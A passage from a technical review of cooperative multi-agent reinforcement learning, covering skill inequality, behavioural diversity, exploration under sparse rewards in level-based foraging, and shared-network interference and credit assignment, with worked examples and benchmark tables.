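If all three agents must succeed, the team's chance of success is the product of their skills, which is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343 in the equal team and 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315 in the unequal one. If one success is enough, the team fails only when all three agents fail. The probability of this is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 in the equal team and 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015 in the unequal one, so inequality raises the success rate from 0.973 to 0.985. In general, if the skills are m + d, m and m − d, the spread d lowers the success rate by md² when all must succeed and raises it by (1 − m)d² when one success is enough. For an additive task, the spread does not change the average result.

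Economists know the case in which everything must go right as the O-ring model. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the component whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A product requires n tasks, and a worker's skill q is the expected share of the product's value that survives that worker's task. Expected output is

E(y) = kᵅ · (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ) · nB,

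where k is capital, α sets how strongly output responds to it, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. Because the skills multiply, an improvement in one worker is worth more when the others are good. In a three-person team, raising one worker's skill by 0.1 adds 0.081 to the product if the other two are at 0.9, but only 0.025 if they are at 0.5.

Kremer concludes that firms will group workers of similar skill. If we split two workers at 0.9 and two at 0.5 into pairs, pairing like with like gives products of 0.81 and 0.25, a total of 1.06, while two mixed pairs give 0.45 each, a total of 0.90. The result reverses when only one worker in each pair needs to succeed, as with a pilot and a backup pilot. Like pairs then succeed with probabilities 0.99 and 0.75, a total of 1.74, while mixed pairs succeed with probability 0.95 each, a total of 1.90. Kremer notes that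 in this case it is best to match the highest skill with the lowest.

The model assumes that several weak workers cannot replace a strong one. In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, Jones contrasts jobs where this holds with "foolproof" jobs, where two mediocre workers are worth one excellent worker.

All these ceilings depend on what the team is allowed to do. The figure of 0.315 holds only if each agent must perform its own step. If the 0.9 agent may perform all three, the team succeeds with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, more than twice the uniform team's 0.343. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck make the same point about climbers, whose party can do better than its weakest member could alone if the best climbers go ahead and fix ropes for the others. Unequal skill lowers the ceiling of a conjunctive task mainly when something prevents the stronger agents from helping the weaker ones, such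 as a deadline or a step that only the weak agent can reach.

The lost ability also depends on how many times each agent may try its step. With two tries, the uniform team succeeds with probability 0.754 and the unequal team with 0.676, so the lost ability grows from 2.8 percentage points with one try to 7.8. With ten tries, it shrinks to about 0.1 points because even the weakest agent almost always succeeds at least once.

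Research on human groups uses a similar split between ability and coordination. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck quote a 1975 formula in which a group's actual performance equals its potential minus process losses plus process gains. Psychologists estimate the potential by having people work separately and combining their results. For brainstorming, they seat people in separate rooms and merge the lists of ideas, counting duplicates once. Groups that talk to each other rarely match the merged list, mostly because only one person can speak at a time. A group can exceed its estimated potential if working together makes its members more capable or more motivated, but it cannot exceed V*, which is the best that its members could do together.

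A team gains little from high potential if it cannot tell which member is right. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 experiment in which US Air Force crews, each made up of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner, had to agree on the answer to a problem. Crews failed to adopt the correct solution one time in ten when the pilot had found it beforehand, and one time in three when the gunner, who had the lowest status, had found it. One member already had the answer in both cases, so the crews' potential was the same and the difference was a loss of coordination. Likewise, the team in the three-agent example reaches 0.985 only if it recognises a success when one occurs.

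### When different behaviour pays

The most general mathematical treatment of how contributions combine concerns behaviour rather than skill. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) asked when a team whose members may act differently can earn more reward than one whose members all act the same.

The model has N agents who divide their effort among M tasks. Agent i puts effort r_ij into task j, and its efforts add up to at most 1. An inner aggregator T combines all agents' efforts on a task into a score, and an outer aggregator U combines the task scores into the team's reward, R = U(T₁, …, T_M). For both aggregators, the order of the inputs doesn't matter, and the output never falls when an input rises. The heterogeneity gain is ΔR = R_het − R_hom, where R_het is the best reward when agents may divide their effort differently and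 R_hom is the best reward when all must divide it identically.

The simplest example has two agents and two tasks, with T as the maximum and U as the minimum. A task's score is the larger of the two agents' efforts on it, and the team earns the lower of the two scores. If both agents must act alike, they do best when each puts half its effort into each task, so both tasks score one half and the team earns one half. If each agent takes a different task, both tasks score 1 and the team earns 1, a gain of one half.

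The theorems depend on whether an aggregator favours even or uneven inputs. Efforts of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same sum as efforts of 0.5 and 0.5 but are less even. A function is Schur-convex if it never falls when the same total becomes less even, and Schur-concave if it never rises. The maximum is Schur-convex, the minimum is Schur-concave, and the sum is both. The main results are:

- If the inner aggregators are Schur-concave, the gain is zero. To see why, replace each agent's effort on a task by the team's average effort on that task. Every task still receives the same total, every agent stays within its budget, and no score falls. Identical agents can therefore do as well as any others.
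- If the inner aggregators are strictly Schur-convex and the outer one rises strictly with every task score, the gain is positive, unless every optimal plan for identical agents puts all effort into a single task.
- If the task scores always add up to the same constant and the outer aggregator is strictly Schur-convex, the gain is zero, because the team does best by putting everyone on one task.

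A parameter can move an aggregator smoothly between these regimes. Softmax, for example, is a weighted average that gives more weight to large inputs as its parameter t rises. If t is positive and the outer aggregator does not favour uneven scores, two agents on two tasks gain at least eᵗ/(eᵗ + 1) − ½ with softmax. This lower bound is 0.23 at t = 1 and approaches one half as t grows.

Amir and colleagues then tested whether learning agents realise these gains. They used MAPPO to train teams whose agents each had their own network and teams whose agents shared one, then subtracted the shared-network teams' reward from the separate-network teams' reward. The table shows three of the reward rules they used, each named with the outer aggregator first. The theory predicts a positive gain for "min of max" and "mean of max" and none for "max of min", which rewards agents for all working on the same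 task. Reward scales differ between the rows.

| Setting | Min of max | Mean of max | Max of min |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step game, 2 agents, 2 tasks | 0.504 ± 0.007 | 0.496 ± 0.001 | −0.003 ± 0.002 |
| One-step game, 4 agents, 4 tasks | 0.690 ± 0.026 | 0.722 ± 0.002 | −0.037 ± 0.023 |
| Moving to 2 goals | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.12 ± 0.09 | −0.08 ± 0.06 |
| Chasing 2 escapees | 3.47 ± 0.23 | 0.36 ± 1.44 | −0.02 ± 0.09 |
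| Football drill | 1.76 ± 0.72 | 1.18 ± 0.11 | not tested |

The measured gains match the predicted 0.5 almost exactly with two agents and are slightly below the predicted 0.75 with four. In the moving task, agents that shared a network headed for the midpoint between the goals, while agents with separate networks took one goal each. In the football drill, the team received the usual reward for playing well, plus a reward for having one player attend to the ball and another to the opponent. The theory therefore applied to only part of the total reward, but it still predicted where a gain appeared. The weakest result is "mean of max" in the chasing task, where the spread is four times the gain.

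In a version with eight agents and eight tasks, each agent had to pick a single task, and "max of min" gave a reward only if all picked the same one. The gain was −0.75 ± 0.5. Both kinds of team could have earned the full reward, so the whole difference was shortfall. Amir and colleagues report that agents with separate networks needed longer to settle on a common task, and that further training brought such gaps to zero. Comparing the teams too early would have made slow learning look like a lasting disadvantage.

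Agents that share a network can sometimes still act differently. When Amir and colleagues gave agents in the moving task a sensor for detecting nearby teammates, the gain shrank as the sensor's range grew, because agents with the same network could see each other and split up.

These theorems do not directly address unequal skill. Amir and colleagues assume agents with identical capabilities. Level-based foraging, a benchmark they analyse, allows agents to have different skill levels, but they set every level to 1. They remark that when capabilities differ, heterogeneous behaviour is "often trivially necessary". The mathematics of evenness still applies to the example of the three agents, because skills of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 are a less even version of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. This inequality lowers the product of skills, which is Schur-concave, and raises the chance of at least one success, which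 is Schur-convex.

Agents that are free to behave differently can still behave identically, so this freedom never lowers the best result a team can achieve, and in theory ΔR is never negative. The analogy does not hold for unequal skills, because a team cannot choose to make them equal, and its best possible result can be lower than a uniform team's. A positive ΔR is therefore evidence for letting agents act differently, not for giving them different abilities.

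### Measuring cooperation directly

The decomposition uses only success rates, so it detects poor coordination only when that coordination makes the team fail. Several researchers have measured cooperation itself. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) did so in *Who is Helping Whom?*, using Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it. They describe each action by the facts it requires and the facts it makes true. Two actions are interdependent if one cook's action makes a fact true that the other cook's later action requires, as when one puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up. The interdependence is constructive if the object eventually contributes to the goal and the cooks do not just pass it back and forth.

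The study used one kitchen where the cooks had to cooperate to make soup and another where either could make it alone. It tested four existing agents, COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP, all trained to work with unfamiliar partners. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, a pair of COLE agents and a pair of HSP agents each earned a reward of 120, but the COLE pair averaged 10.23 constructive interdependences and the HSP pair only 1.82. When the agents worked with people, reward and constructive interdependence correlated strongly where cooperation was required (r = 0.81) and weakly where it was optional (r = 0.19). Reward is therefore a reasonable indicator of cooperation only when the team cannot succeed without cooperating.

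Biswas and colleagues also paired the agents with a scripted cook that kept placing onions on the counter for its partner. As a ceiling for this form of cooperation, they used the number of interdependences that would occur if both cooks followed the script. COLE reached 0.60 out of a possible 4.43 and left 89% of the offered onions unused. MEP reached either 0.83 or 1.83 out of 6.59 (the paper's table and text give different figures). HSP and FCP used none of the onions and earned no reward. With human partners, the agents ignored 70% to 98% of offers where cooperation was optional, but only 37% to 41% where it was required.

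Low interdependence is not necessarily a fault, though. When Biswas and colleagues retrained three of the agents with a bonus for constructive interdependence, the agents cooperated more but earned about the same task reward. Where two cooks can do just as well separately, a low count may only mean that they worked separately.

Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, similarly found that teams can coordinate better without achieving noticeably higher returns. In their simulation, agents choose among scattered tasks, and if several pick the same task, the closest one gets it and the others lose a turn. In 121 of 276 comparisons between learning algorithms, the average returns were within 1% of each other. In 38 of those 121, one algorithm's agents lost at least twice as many turns as the other's. Penalising such clashes during training reduced their rate by 4% to 22%,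 depending on the algorithm, but changed the task return by less than 0.4%.

Measures of conflict can also mislead in the other direction. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, Cardei and colleagues found that agents trained with MAPPO almost never got in each other's way but made only 0.12 deliveries per episode. These agents had few conflicts because they did little work. Agents trained with an independent version of the same algorithm blocked each other about 14 times as often and made 2.7 deliveries per episode.

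For teams with complementary abilities, a more specific measure is the share of successes that depended on cooperation. *Beyond Task Performance* (2026) proposes this measure for a task in which one group of agents searches for targets and another destroys them. It also measures the delay between the two groups' peaks in activity, but some delay is normal when one group has to wait for the other's results.

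None of these counts alone can distinguish a team that had no need to cooperate from one that tried and failed. Molinghen and colleagues make this distinction by combining a count with their exact planner. They record who shielded whom, and when, as a graph with an arrow from each helper to the agent it helped, and define six patterns of help, such as one agent helping several others or several agents helping one. They then use the planner to certify which pattern every winning plan for a layout must contain. On the certified layouts, at most 1.88% of episodes showed the required pattern at the end of training. Agents still earned reward for reaching exits individually, so their scores rose during training even though the teams almost never won.

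## Finding a working plan when only one agent can do each step

Agents that learn by trial and error have to complete a task by accident before they can learn from a reward for completing it. Such accidents are rarer when only one member of a team can do each step, so the team may perform worse than it could because it seldom finds a plan that works. Unequal skill can also make a working plan easier to find, because it can settle who does what.

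### Counting the plans that work

Suppose a team of three agents has a task with three consecutive steps. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to assign the steps to the agents. In a uniform team, all 27 assignments work, including those in which one agent does everything. In a forced-cooperation team with one capable agent per step, only one assignment works. In a specialised team, all 27 work, but some are slower.

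A toy model converts this count into the time a team needs to finish. Untrained agents act at random, and in each time step every agent that can do the current step has a probability of 0.05 of choosing the right action. If all three agents can do it, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³ = 0.143. If only one can, it is 0.05. To finish the three steps, the uniform team needs 3/0.143 = 21 time steps on average, and the forced-cooperation team needs 3/0.05 = 60. The table shows how often each team finishes within 50 time steps, the limit in the hospital simulation, and how this changes when the task is longer or the right action is less likely to be chosen.

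| Steps in the task | Chance per capable agent | Uniform team finishes | Forced-cooperation team finishes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 98% | 46% | 2 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 74% | 3.8% | 19 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 19% | 1.4% | 13 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.36% | 0.0011% | 330 |

The ratio grows as success becomes rarer. When hits are very rare, three capable agents produce about three times as many as one. A three-step task needs three hits, so the uniform team succeeds up to 3³ = 27 times as often, the same as the number of assignments. For six steps the limit is 3⁶ = 729.

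None of this lowers the best performance the forced-cooperation team can reach. Once every agent has learned to take the right action immediately, both teams finish a three-step task in three time steps. Under this mechanism, the performance gap should therefore be wide early in training and close later, provided the forced-cooperation team succeeds often enough to learn.

### From rare success to slow learning

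Without any reward, a learning algorithm has nothing to learn from. A Q-function that starts at zero stays there, because every update moves it towards a target that is also zero. In MAPPO, every action turns out as well as expected, so no action becomes more likely. The agents keep acting at random, and their chance of success stays the same.

How much this matters depends on how rare success is. In the second row of the table, the forced-cooperation team takes about 26 episodes to reach its first success, which is negligible in a training run of 2 million time steps, or 40,000 episodes. In the last row, the uniform team succeeds about once in 280 episodes, so it can start learning early. The forced-cooperation team succeeds about once in 92,000 episodes, so it will probably finish training without receiving any reward.

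Intermediate rewards reduce the problem because the agents have to complete fewer steps by chance before they are rewarded. If the teams in the last row get a reward for finishing the first step, the forced-cooperation team earns it in 39% of episodes and the uniform team in 78%, so the ratio falls from 330 to 2. Once the agents have learned the first step, they reach the second one sooner, and so on along the chain.

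The hospital simulation rewards partial progress in this way, which makes severe starvation unlikely. Its skill levels weaken the explanation further. If a level-3 agent completes three compressions in one action, the forced-cooperation team needs one hit from one agent, which takes 20 time steps on average in the toy model. The uniform team needs three hits from any of three agents, which takes 21. Adding the breaths brings the totals to 40 steps for the forced-cooperation team and 35 for the uniform team. This handicap looks too small to explain why QMIX's success rate in the longer task fell from 0.78 to 0.40. The explanation fits the specialised team even less well. That team should find a working plan sooner than the uniform team but scored lower, so something other than a shortage of working plans must have held it back.

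### When fixed skills settle who does what

The count changes if three different jobs must happen at the same moment, such as pulling three levers together. If three identical agents each choose a lever independently at random, there are still 27 combinations, but only 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 of them put every agent on a different lever. The team therefore succeeds with probability 6/27, or 22%. This probability falls to 3.8% with five agents and five levers, and to 0.24% with eight of each. If each agent can pull only one lever, a different one for each agent, and attempts only that one, the team covers all the levers every time.

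The condition that agents attempt only what they can do is essential. If the agents in a forced-cooperation team ignore their own limits, the team also chooses among 27 combinations, only one of which works. It then succeeds 3.7% of the time, less often than the uniform team.

Even then, the forced-cooperation team may learn more from its rare successes. In the uniform team, whichever lever agent A picks, the other two agents cover the remaining levers with probability 2/9. A's expected reward is therefore the same for all three levers, and only chance can lead it to prefer one. In the forced-cooperation team, A is rewarded with probability 1/9 when it picks its own lever, because both teammates must also pick correctly, and never when it picks another. A is rewarded less often, but only for the right choice.

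Like fixed skills, separate networks or identifiers also break the tie, as they do for the two robots in the doorway. Without them, a uniform team whose agents all see the same thing covers all the levers at most 22% of the time.

Timing should mostly determine which effect is larger. When steps follow one another and there is time to spare, spare agents help and nobody has to settle on a role, so a uniform team should learn faster. When different jobs must happen at once, and agents know or soon learn what they can do, fixed skills should help more, especially in large teams. Intermediate rewards and long training should shrink both effects. If every agent must do the same thing at once, neither effect applies, because the team has no spare agents and no roles to settle.

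### Foraging when nobody can be spared

Level-based foraging is a benchmark in which agents walk around a grid and collect food. Every agent and every food item has a level. A group of agents next to an item can collect it by trying at the same time, if their levels add up to at least the item's level. An agent's level is its skill, and several weak agents can replace a strong one.

*Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also uses a cooperative variant in which each item's level equals the sum of all the agents' levels, so everyone must load it together. Unequal levels make no difference to what the team can do in this variant, because a level-1 agent is as necessary as a level-3 one. The variant can therefore test a central part of the exploration argument, that learning fails when no agent can be spared, but not the effect of unequal skill itself.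 In the toy model, two agents both choose a given action in the same time step with probability 0.05² = 0.0025, or once in 400 time steps, and three agents do so once in 8,000.

The early results fit this. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2020) compared nine algorithms, training those that reuse old experience for 2 million time steps and the others for 20 million. In the cooperative variant of the foraging task, with two agents on an 8 × 8 grid, IQL, VDN and MAPPO all reached the maximum return of 1.00, and QMIX reached 0.96. No algorithm learned the cooperative variant with three or more agents. The number of agents was not an obstacle in itself, since the same four algorithms scored between 0.84 and 0.99 with three agents in ordinary foraging on a 10 × 10 grid.

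Five years later, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues tested eleven algorithms on cooperative foraging in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), running each for 10 million time steps. The table shows the average return of four of them. A return of 1 means the team collected everything. QPLEX is similar to QMIX but more flexible, and MAA2C resembles MAPPO but uses each batch of experience only once.

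| Agents | Grid | Sight (cells) | QMIX | QPLEX | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 × 12 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 8 × 8 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 9 × 9 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 11 × 11 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 30 × 30 | 7 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

Three agents failed earlier but can now learn the task on small grids. But adding a third agent still makes the task harder to learn. Two agents did well on the 12 × 12 grid, while three almost always failed on a slightly smaller one, even though the three could see farther.

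The spread between runs also suggests that the difficulty is in finding the first reward. QPLEX scored 0.60 ± 0.49 on the 9 × 9 grid, exactly the average and standard deviation that five runs would have if three learned the task perfectly and two never earned anything. A team that found the reward but coordinated imperfectly would be more likely to get a middling score on every run.

MAA2C scored 0.71 in the seven-agent task but zero with three agents on the 11 × 11 grid, even though the seven-agent grid is much larger. Papoudakis and colleagues advise using the cooperative variant with at most four agents, presumably because an item has only four neighbouring cells from which agents can load it, so at least three of the seven agents are not needed to collect any item. These spare agents may explain the difference in scores, although the seven agents also saw farther.

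*Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) reports that only its own method found any valuable states in the 11 × 11 tasks. Teams trained with the other methods earned no reward throughout training because they didn't explore well enough to find those states, even though the tasks were possible.

### Intermediate rewards in foraging

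If a lack of reward is the obstacle, rewarding agents for partial progress should help. In *Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* (2025), three agents on a 9 × 9 grid must load the only food item together. The team earns 0.33 each time an agent first reaches the food and 1 more for loading it. QMIX learned this task well enough to supply examples of play at the maximum return, whereas it scored zero on the 9 × 9 grid used by Papadopoulos and colleagues. However, the agents in the 2025 paper always started from the same positions and had one item to find instead of two, so the intermediate reward explains only part of the difference.

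In *LLM-ALSO*, Wu, Zheng and Xiong (2026) made a cleaner comparison in ordinary foraging, where not every item needs the whole team. They added rewards for behavior such as approaching food, exploring the grid and being ready to load together, but judged the agents only on the food they collected. One version kept the extra rewards fixed. In another, language models proposed changes to these rewards during training, and each change was adopted or rejected based on short trial runs.

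With three agents and four items on a 15 × 15 grid, MAPPO's best return rose from 0.75 without extra rewards to 0.84 with fixed ones and 0.98 with adaptive ones. The spread between runs was about 0.1 for the first two, so the benefit of fixed rewards is uncertain. Adaptive rewards did clearly better, but they required about 12 million time steps of trial runs on top of the 10 million in the final run.

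QMIX barely improved on the same grid, from 0.05 to 0.06 and 0.10, although it trained for only about 2 million time steps. In an easier task with two agents and one item, fixed rewards lowered its best return from 0.85 to 0.76, while adaptive ones raised it to 0.95. Intermediate rewards can evidently relieve the shortage, but poorly chosen ones may lead agents to earn the extra reward without getting closer to the food.

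### Behaving differently to find more

The usual remedy for poor exploration is a bonus for trying new things, and some methods reward agents for differing from one another. In cooperative foraging, such rewards often made results worse. EOI, which adds an incentive for individuality to MAA2C, scored zero on the 8 × 8 grid with three agents, where MAA2C alone scored 0.98. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that emphasising individuality can hinder close cooperation.

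A theoretical analysis by Amir and colleagues supports this. For foraging with equally skilled agents, they found that agents benefit from behaving differently from one another only if the team can split into at least two groups that are each strong enough to load an item. With three agents and two items, for example, spreading out doubles what the team can collect in a step if any one agent can load either item, but gains nothing if each item needs all three agents.

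Diversity helped where the reward favoured spreading out. In *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) placed four identical agents at a crossroads with food at the end of each corridor. The upward corridor was three times as long as the shortest. The agents saw only their surroundings and shared a reward only when one of them ate.

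The researchers could set how differently the agents behaved. Each agent's policy was the sum of a common part and an individual part, πᵢ(o) = π_h(o) + (D*/D)·π_{h,i}(o). Here o is the agent's observation, D is the current average difference between the agents' policies, and D* is the desired difference. If D fell below a chosen minimum, the method enlarged the individual parts until D reached it.

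Agents with identical policies all went for the same food. Giving them identifiers let them learn different routes, but they learned more slowly than the teams with enforced diversity and ended with less reward. Only teams with a high minimum level of diversity found all the food, including the food in the longest corridor. Making agents behave differently can therefore matter a great deal when reward is sparse, but this result doesn't show that unequal skill would have the same effect, because the agents had equal abilities and the researchers imposed the differences in behaviour.

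Another of their experiments did involve unequal abilities. Two agents of different sizes, joined by a link, had to pass through two gaps in a wall. At first either agent fitted through either gap, so both ways of assigning agents to gaps worked, and all teams learned the task. Then the researchers narrowed one gap so the larger agent no longer fitted through it. Only one of the two assignments still worked, and the success rate dropped to about 50%, as expected if teams kept choosing between the two assignments as before.

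Agents with separate policies gradually learned to send the larger agent through the larger gap over about 36 million frames of further training, but agents with a shared policy never did. The agents with separate policies therefore recovered from losing a working assignment, and their performance did not drop a second time when the gap widened and later narrowed again.

Bettini and colleagues also found signs that physical differences can determine which role each agent takes. In five-a-side football with a large, slow goalkeeper, medium-sized defenders and small, fast attackers, the agents whose speeds differed most also learned the most different behaviour. Teams with more diverse policies also scored higher. However, the experiment compared policies within one unequal team and did not test whether that team learned faster than five identical players would have. The claim that fixed skills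 help break ties therefore rests mainly on the argument about levers, while the foraging results give direct evidence that agents learn less well when every one of them is needed.

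## Sharing one network and one reward among unequal agents

The hospital's specialised team succeeded less often than the uniform team, although it had at least as many working plans available. The training method may explain this. All three agents in that experiment shared one network and one reward, which suits identical agents better than unequal ones. The network has to produce different behaviour for agents with different skills, and the reward does not show which agent's skill produced it. Agents may also learn at different speeds, so that the faster ones settle into habits before the slower ones become useful.

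### What a single policy can achieve

The two robots in the doorway succeed at most half the time if they run the same policy without identifiers. Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed how fast this limit falls as the team grows. In their example, an even number n of agents each choose 0 or 1 once. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the reverse, and 0 otherwise. Agents with separate policies can earn 1 every time. Agents with a common policy all choose 0 with the same probability θ, so their expected reward is

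J(θ) = 2·[θ(1 − θ)]^(n/2).

This is highest at θ = ½, where it equals 2/2ⁿ. Two agents can therefore earn at most half of the best possible reward, four agents an eighth, and ten agents about 0.2%.

The game would be much easier if any even split earned the reward. Ten agents choosing by coin toss would split evenly 25% of the time, but only 2 of the 252 possible even splits earn the reward. Because it matters which agents choose 0, a team of four or more fails the swap test, just as a team with unequal skills does. A forced-cooperation team would face a similar limit if its members could not observe their own skills.

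As in the doorway example, identifiers remove this limit, and so do skill inputs when the agents' skills differ. The hospital agents had skill levels among their inputs, so the limit cannot explain their results if each agent could tell which levels were its own. But Zhong and colleagues say that agents with identifiers still interfere with one another's learning when their abilities or goals differ.

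### How agents interfere in a shared network

A network learns by moving its weights along a gradient, the direction in which a small change improves the result most. In a shared network, each agent's experience yields a gradient for the same weights. The cosine of the angle between two gradients measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite, in which case a step that helps one agent harms the other.

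A very small network shows how this happens even with identifiers. An agent's probability of going right increases with w·o + vᵢ, where o is its observation, w is a set of shared weights, and vᵢ is a weight that only agent i uses. Two agents observe the same thing, but agent 1 should go right and agent 2 left. Agent 1's gradient pushes w towards o and raises v₁, while agent 2's pushes w away from o and lowers v₂. The cosine between the two gradients is −|o|²/(|o|² + 1), which is 0 when |o|² = 0, −0.5 when |o|² = 1, and −0.9 when |o|² = 9. The weights v₁ and v₂ are enough to solve the problem, but with larger observations, more of each update goes into the shared weights, where the two gradients point in opposite directions.

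Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, measured this effect in two games, one that rewards agents for choosing different actions and one that rewards them for choosing the same action. Each episode lasts ten steps, and the agents can see what everyone did before. The table gives the average reward over ten runs.

| Agents | Different actions: separate networks | Shared network | Shared, with identifier | Same action: separate networks | Shared network | Shared, with identifier |
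|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

With 16 agents that had to act differently, giving the shared network agent identifiers doubled its reward, but agents with separate networks earned about five times as much again. When the agents had to act alike, separate networks did worst. Giving every agent its own network therefore doesn't always help, because a team may need some members to behave the same way.

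Tessera and colleagues then removed the observations and gave the shared network only the agents' identifiers. Despite having less information, the agents got better at choosing different actions at every team size. The cosines between their gradients had been negative with observations, but now the gradients were almost unrelated. This is good evidence that interference had limited the shared network's performance. Even teams of two to four improved, although they have little to observe, so having fewer inputs probably doesn't fully explain the gain.

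Most tasks require observations, so Tessera and colleagues instead proposed adding a second network, called a hypernetwork, that takes an agent's identifier and produces the weights of that agent's policy. The method averages each agent's experience separately before combining it with the others'. In a task where four agents have to spread out, it did as well as giving each agent its own network, while an ordinary shared network with identifiers did poorly.

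The agents in these games need to behave differently but have equal skills. Zhong and colleagues instead tested agents with different bodies by dividing a simulated walking robot among two or six agents, each controlling different joints. They trained the agents with and without a shared network. Sharing led to worse final policies, especially with six agents. But in *CocoRNA* (2026), which divides the design of an RNA molecule among several agents, a shared policy did only slightly worse than separate ones.

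### Differences the network cannot observe

A shared network without identifiers has to infer each agent's role from that agent's observations. In a 2023 paper, Bettini and colleagues tested how well this works in robot teams by comparing HetGPPO, in which every robot has its own network, with GPPO, in which all robots share one network that receives no identifiers. Under both methods, robots exchange messages with their neighbours.

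One task resembled the 2024 experiment with two linked agents and two gaps, except that the gaps differed in size from the start and their order varied. Again, only the team with separate networks learned to get through. Each robot observed its speed and its position relative to the gaps and the goal. None of these depended on its size, so a shared network received no information that distinguished the robots.

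Sometimes a difference in skill does affect the observations. Bettini and colleagues rewarded a heavy and a light robot for the speed of the faster one, minus the energy they used, so the best plan was for the heavy robot to stay still. A shared network began by applying the same force to both robots, which made the light one move faster. The network could then use the difference in speed to identify them, and it stopped pushing the heavy one. When the speed measurements were noisy, it sometimes misidentified the robots and pushed the heavy one. The noise did not affect separate networks, because each robot's best action did not depend on what it observed.

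Noise during training had a similar effect in a task where two identical robots carried an unevenly weighted link through a single gap. Without noise, separate networks and a shared network both solved the task. With a noise level of 0.2, separate networks still succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the shared network succeeded less than 40% of the time.

Equally skilled robots can have the same problem. When two identical robots met in a narrow corridor and one had to give way, separate networks learned the solution in 20 training iterations and a shared network in about 300. Both approaches completed all ten simulated test runs. On real robots, the shared network completed only five of ten runs within a minute, because errors in the measured speeds made the robots repeatedly switch which one should give way.

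These results show that a shared network can fail completely when the right action depends on an agent's skill and the network's input doesn't include that skill. They are weaker evidence about interference between gradients, because Bettini and colleagues did not test a shared network that received each robot's size or identifying number.

### What each algorithm learns from one episode

Each agent has to learn what to do from the team reward, whether or not the agents share a network. Suppose two agents each choose once between treating a patient and waiting. The patient needs one compression, which only agent 1 can give, so the team earns 1 if agent 1 treats and 0 if it waits, whatever agent 2 does. In the first episode both agents treat, so the team earns 1. The Q-functions start at zero, and the learning rate η is 0.1.

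With IQL, both agents raise their estimate for treating from 0 to 0.1, although agent 2's attempt did nothing. After many episodes, agent 2's estimates for both actions approach the probability that agent 1 treats, so the false credit should disappear. But that probability rises as agent 1 learns, and agent 2's estimate rises faster for whichever action it tries more often. Agent 2 may therefore come to prefer treating because it happened to treat early on.

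VDN predicts a team value of 0 + 0 and corrects the error by raising both estimates to 0.1, as IQL does, but the two methods differ in later episodes. VDN's sum can match the reward for all four combinations of actions only if both of agent 2's actions have the same value. If the estimates start at zero and all four combinations occur often enough, agent 1's values settle at 0.75 for treating and −0.25 for waiting, and agent 2's settle at 0.25 for both. The predictions are then always right, so agent 2's values don't change even if agent 1's behaviour does.

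QMIX multiplies each agent's share of the correction by a weight from the mixing network. In a simplified version that adds the two values with weights of one half, both estimates for treating rise to 0.05. The mixing network can then lower agent 2's weight in states where only agent 1 matters and raise it when the patient needs something agent 2 can do. This adjustment isn't necessary, because giving agent 2's two actions equal values would fit the reward just as well.

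MAPPO computes an advantage by comparing the reward with the critic's estimate. Tessera and colleagues write the gradient for agent i as the average of A(h, a)·∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), where h and a are the whole team's histories and actions and the advantage A is the same for every agent. Suppose both agents initially treat half the time and the critic has learned that the starting state is worth 0.5. If both treat and the reward is 1, the advantage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and both become more likely to treat. When agent 1 waits, the advantage is −0.5, and agent 2 becomes less likely to repeat whatever it did. The pushes on agent 2 cancel out on average, but they add noise. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.5 after one episode and 0.05 after 100.

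Misplaced credit should do less harm in a uniform team. If agent 2 could also give compressions, rewarding it for treating would reinforce a useful action even though agent 1 did the work, and a shared network would pass on what it learned to every agent. In a forced-cooperation team, the same reward teaches agent 2 to attempt something it cannot do, and in a shared network its noisy updates also disturb the weights that agent 1 relies on. The specialised team should fall in between, because its less skilled members can do the job, but slowly.

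The hospital results for VDN and QMIX follow this order, but IQL did worst with the specialised team, even though it assigns credit most crudely. Mistaken credit is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and it should matter less if agents already know which treatments they can give.

### Idle agents and large teams

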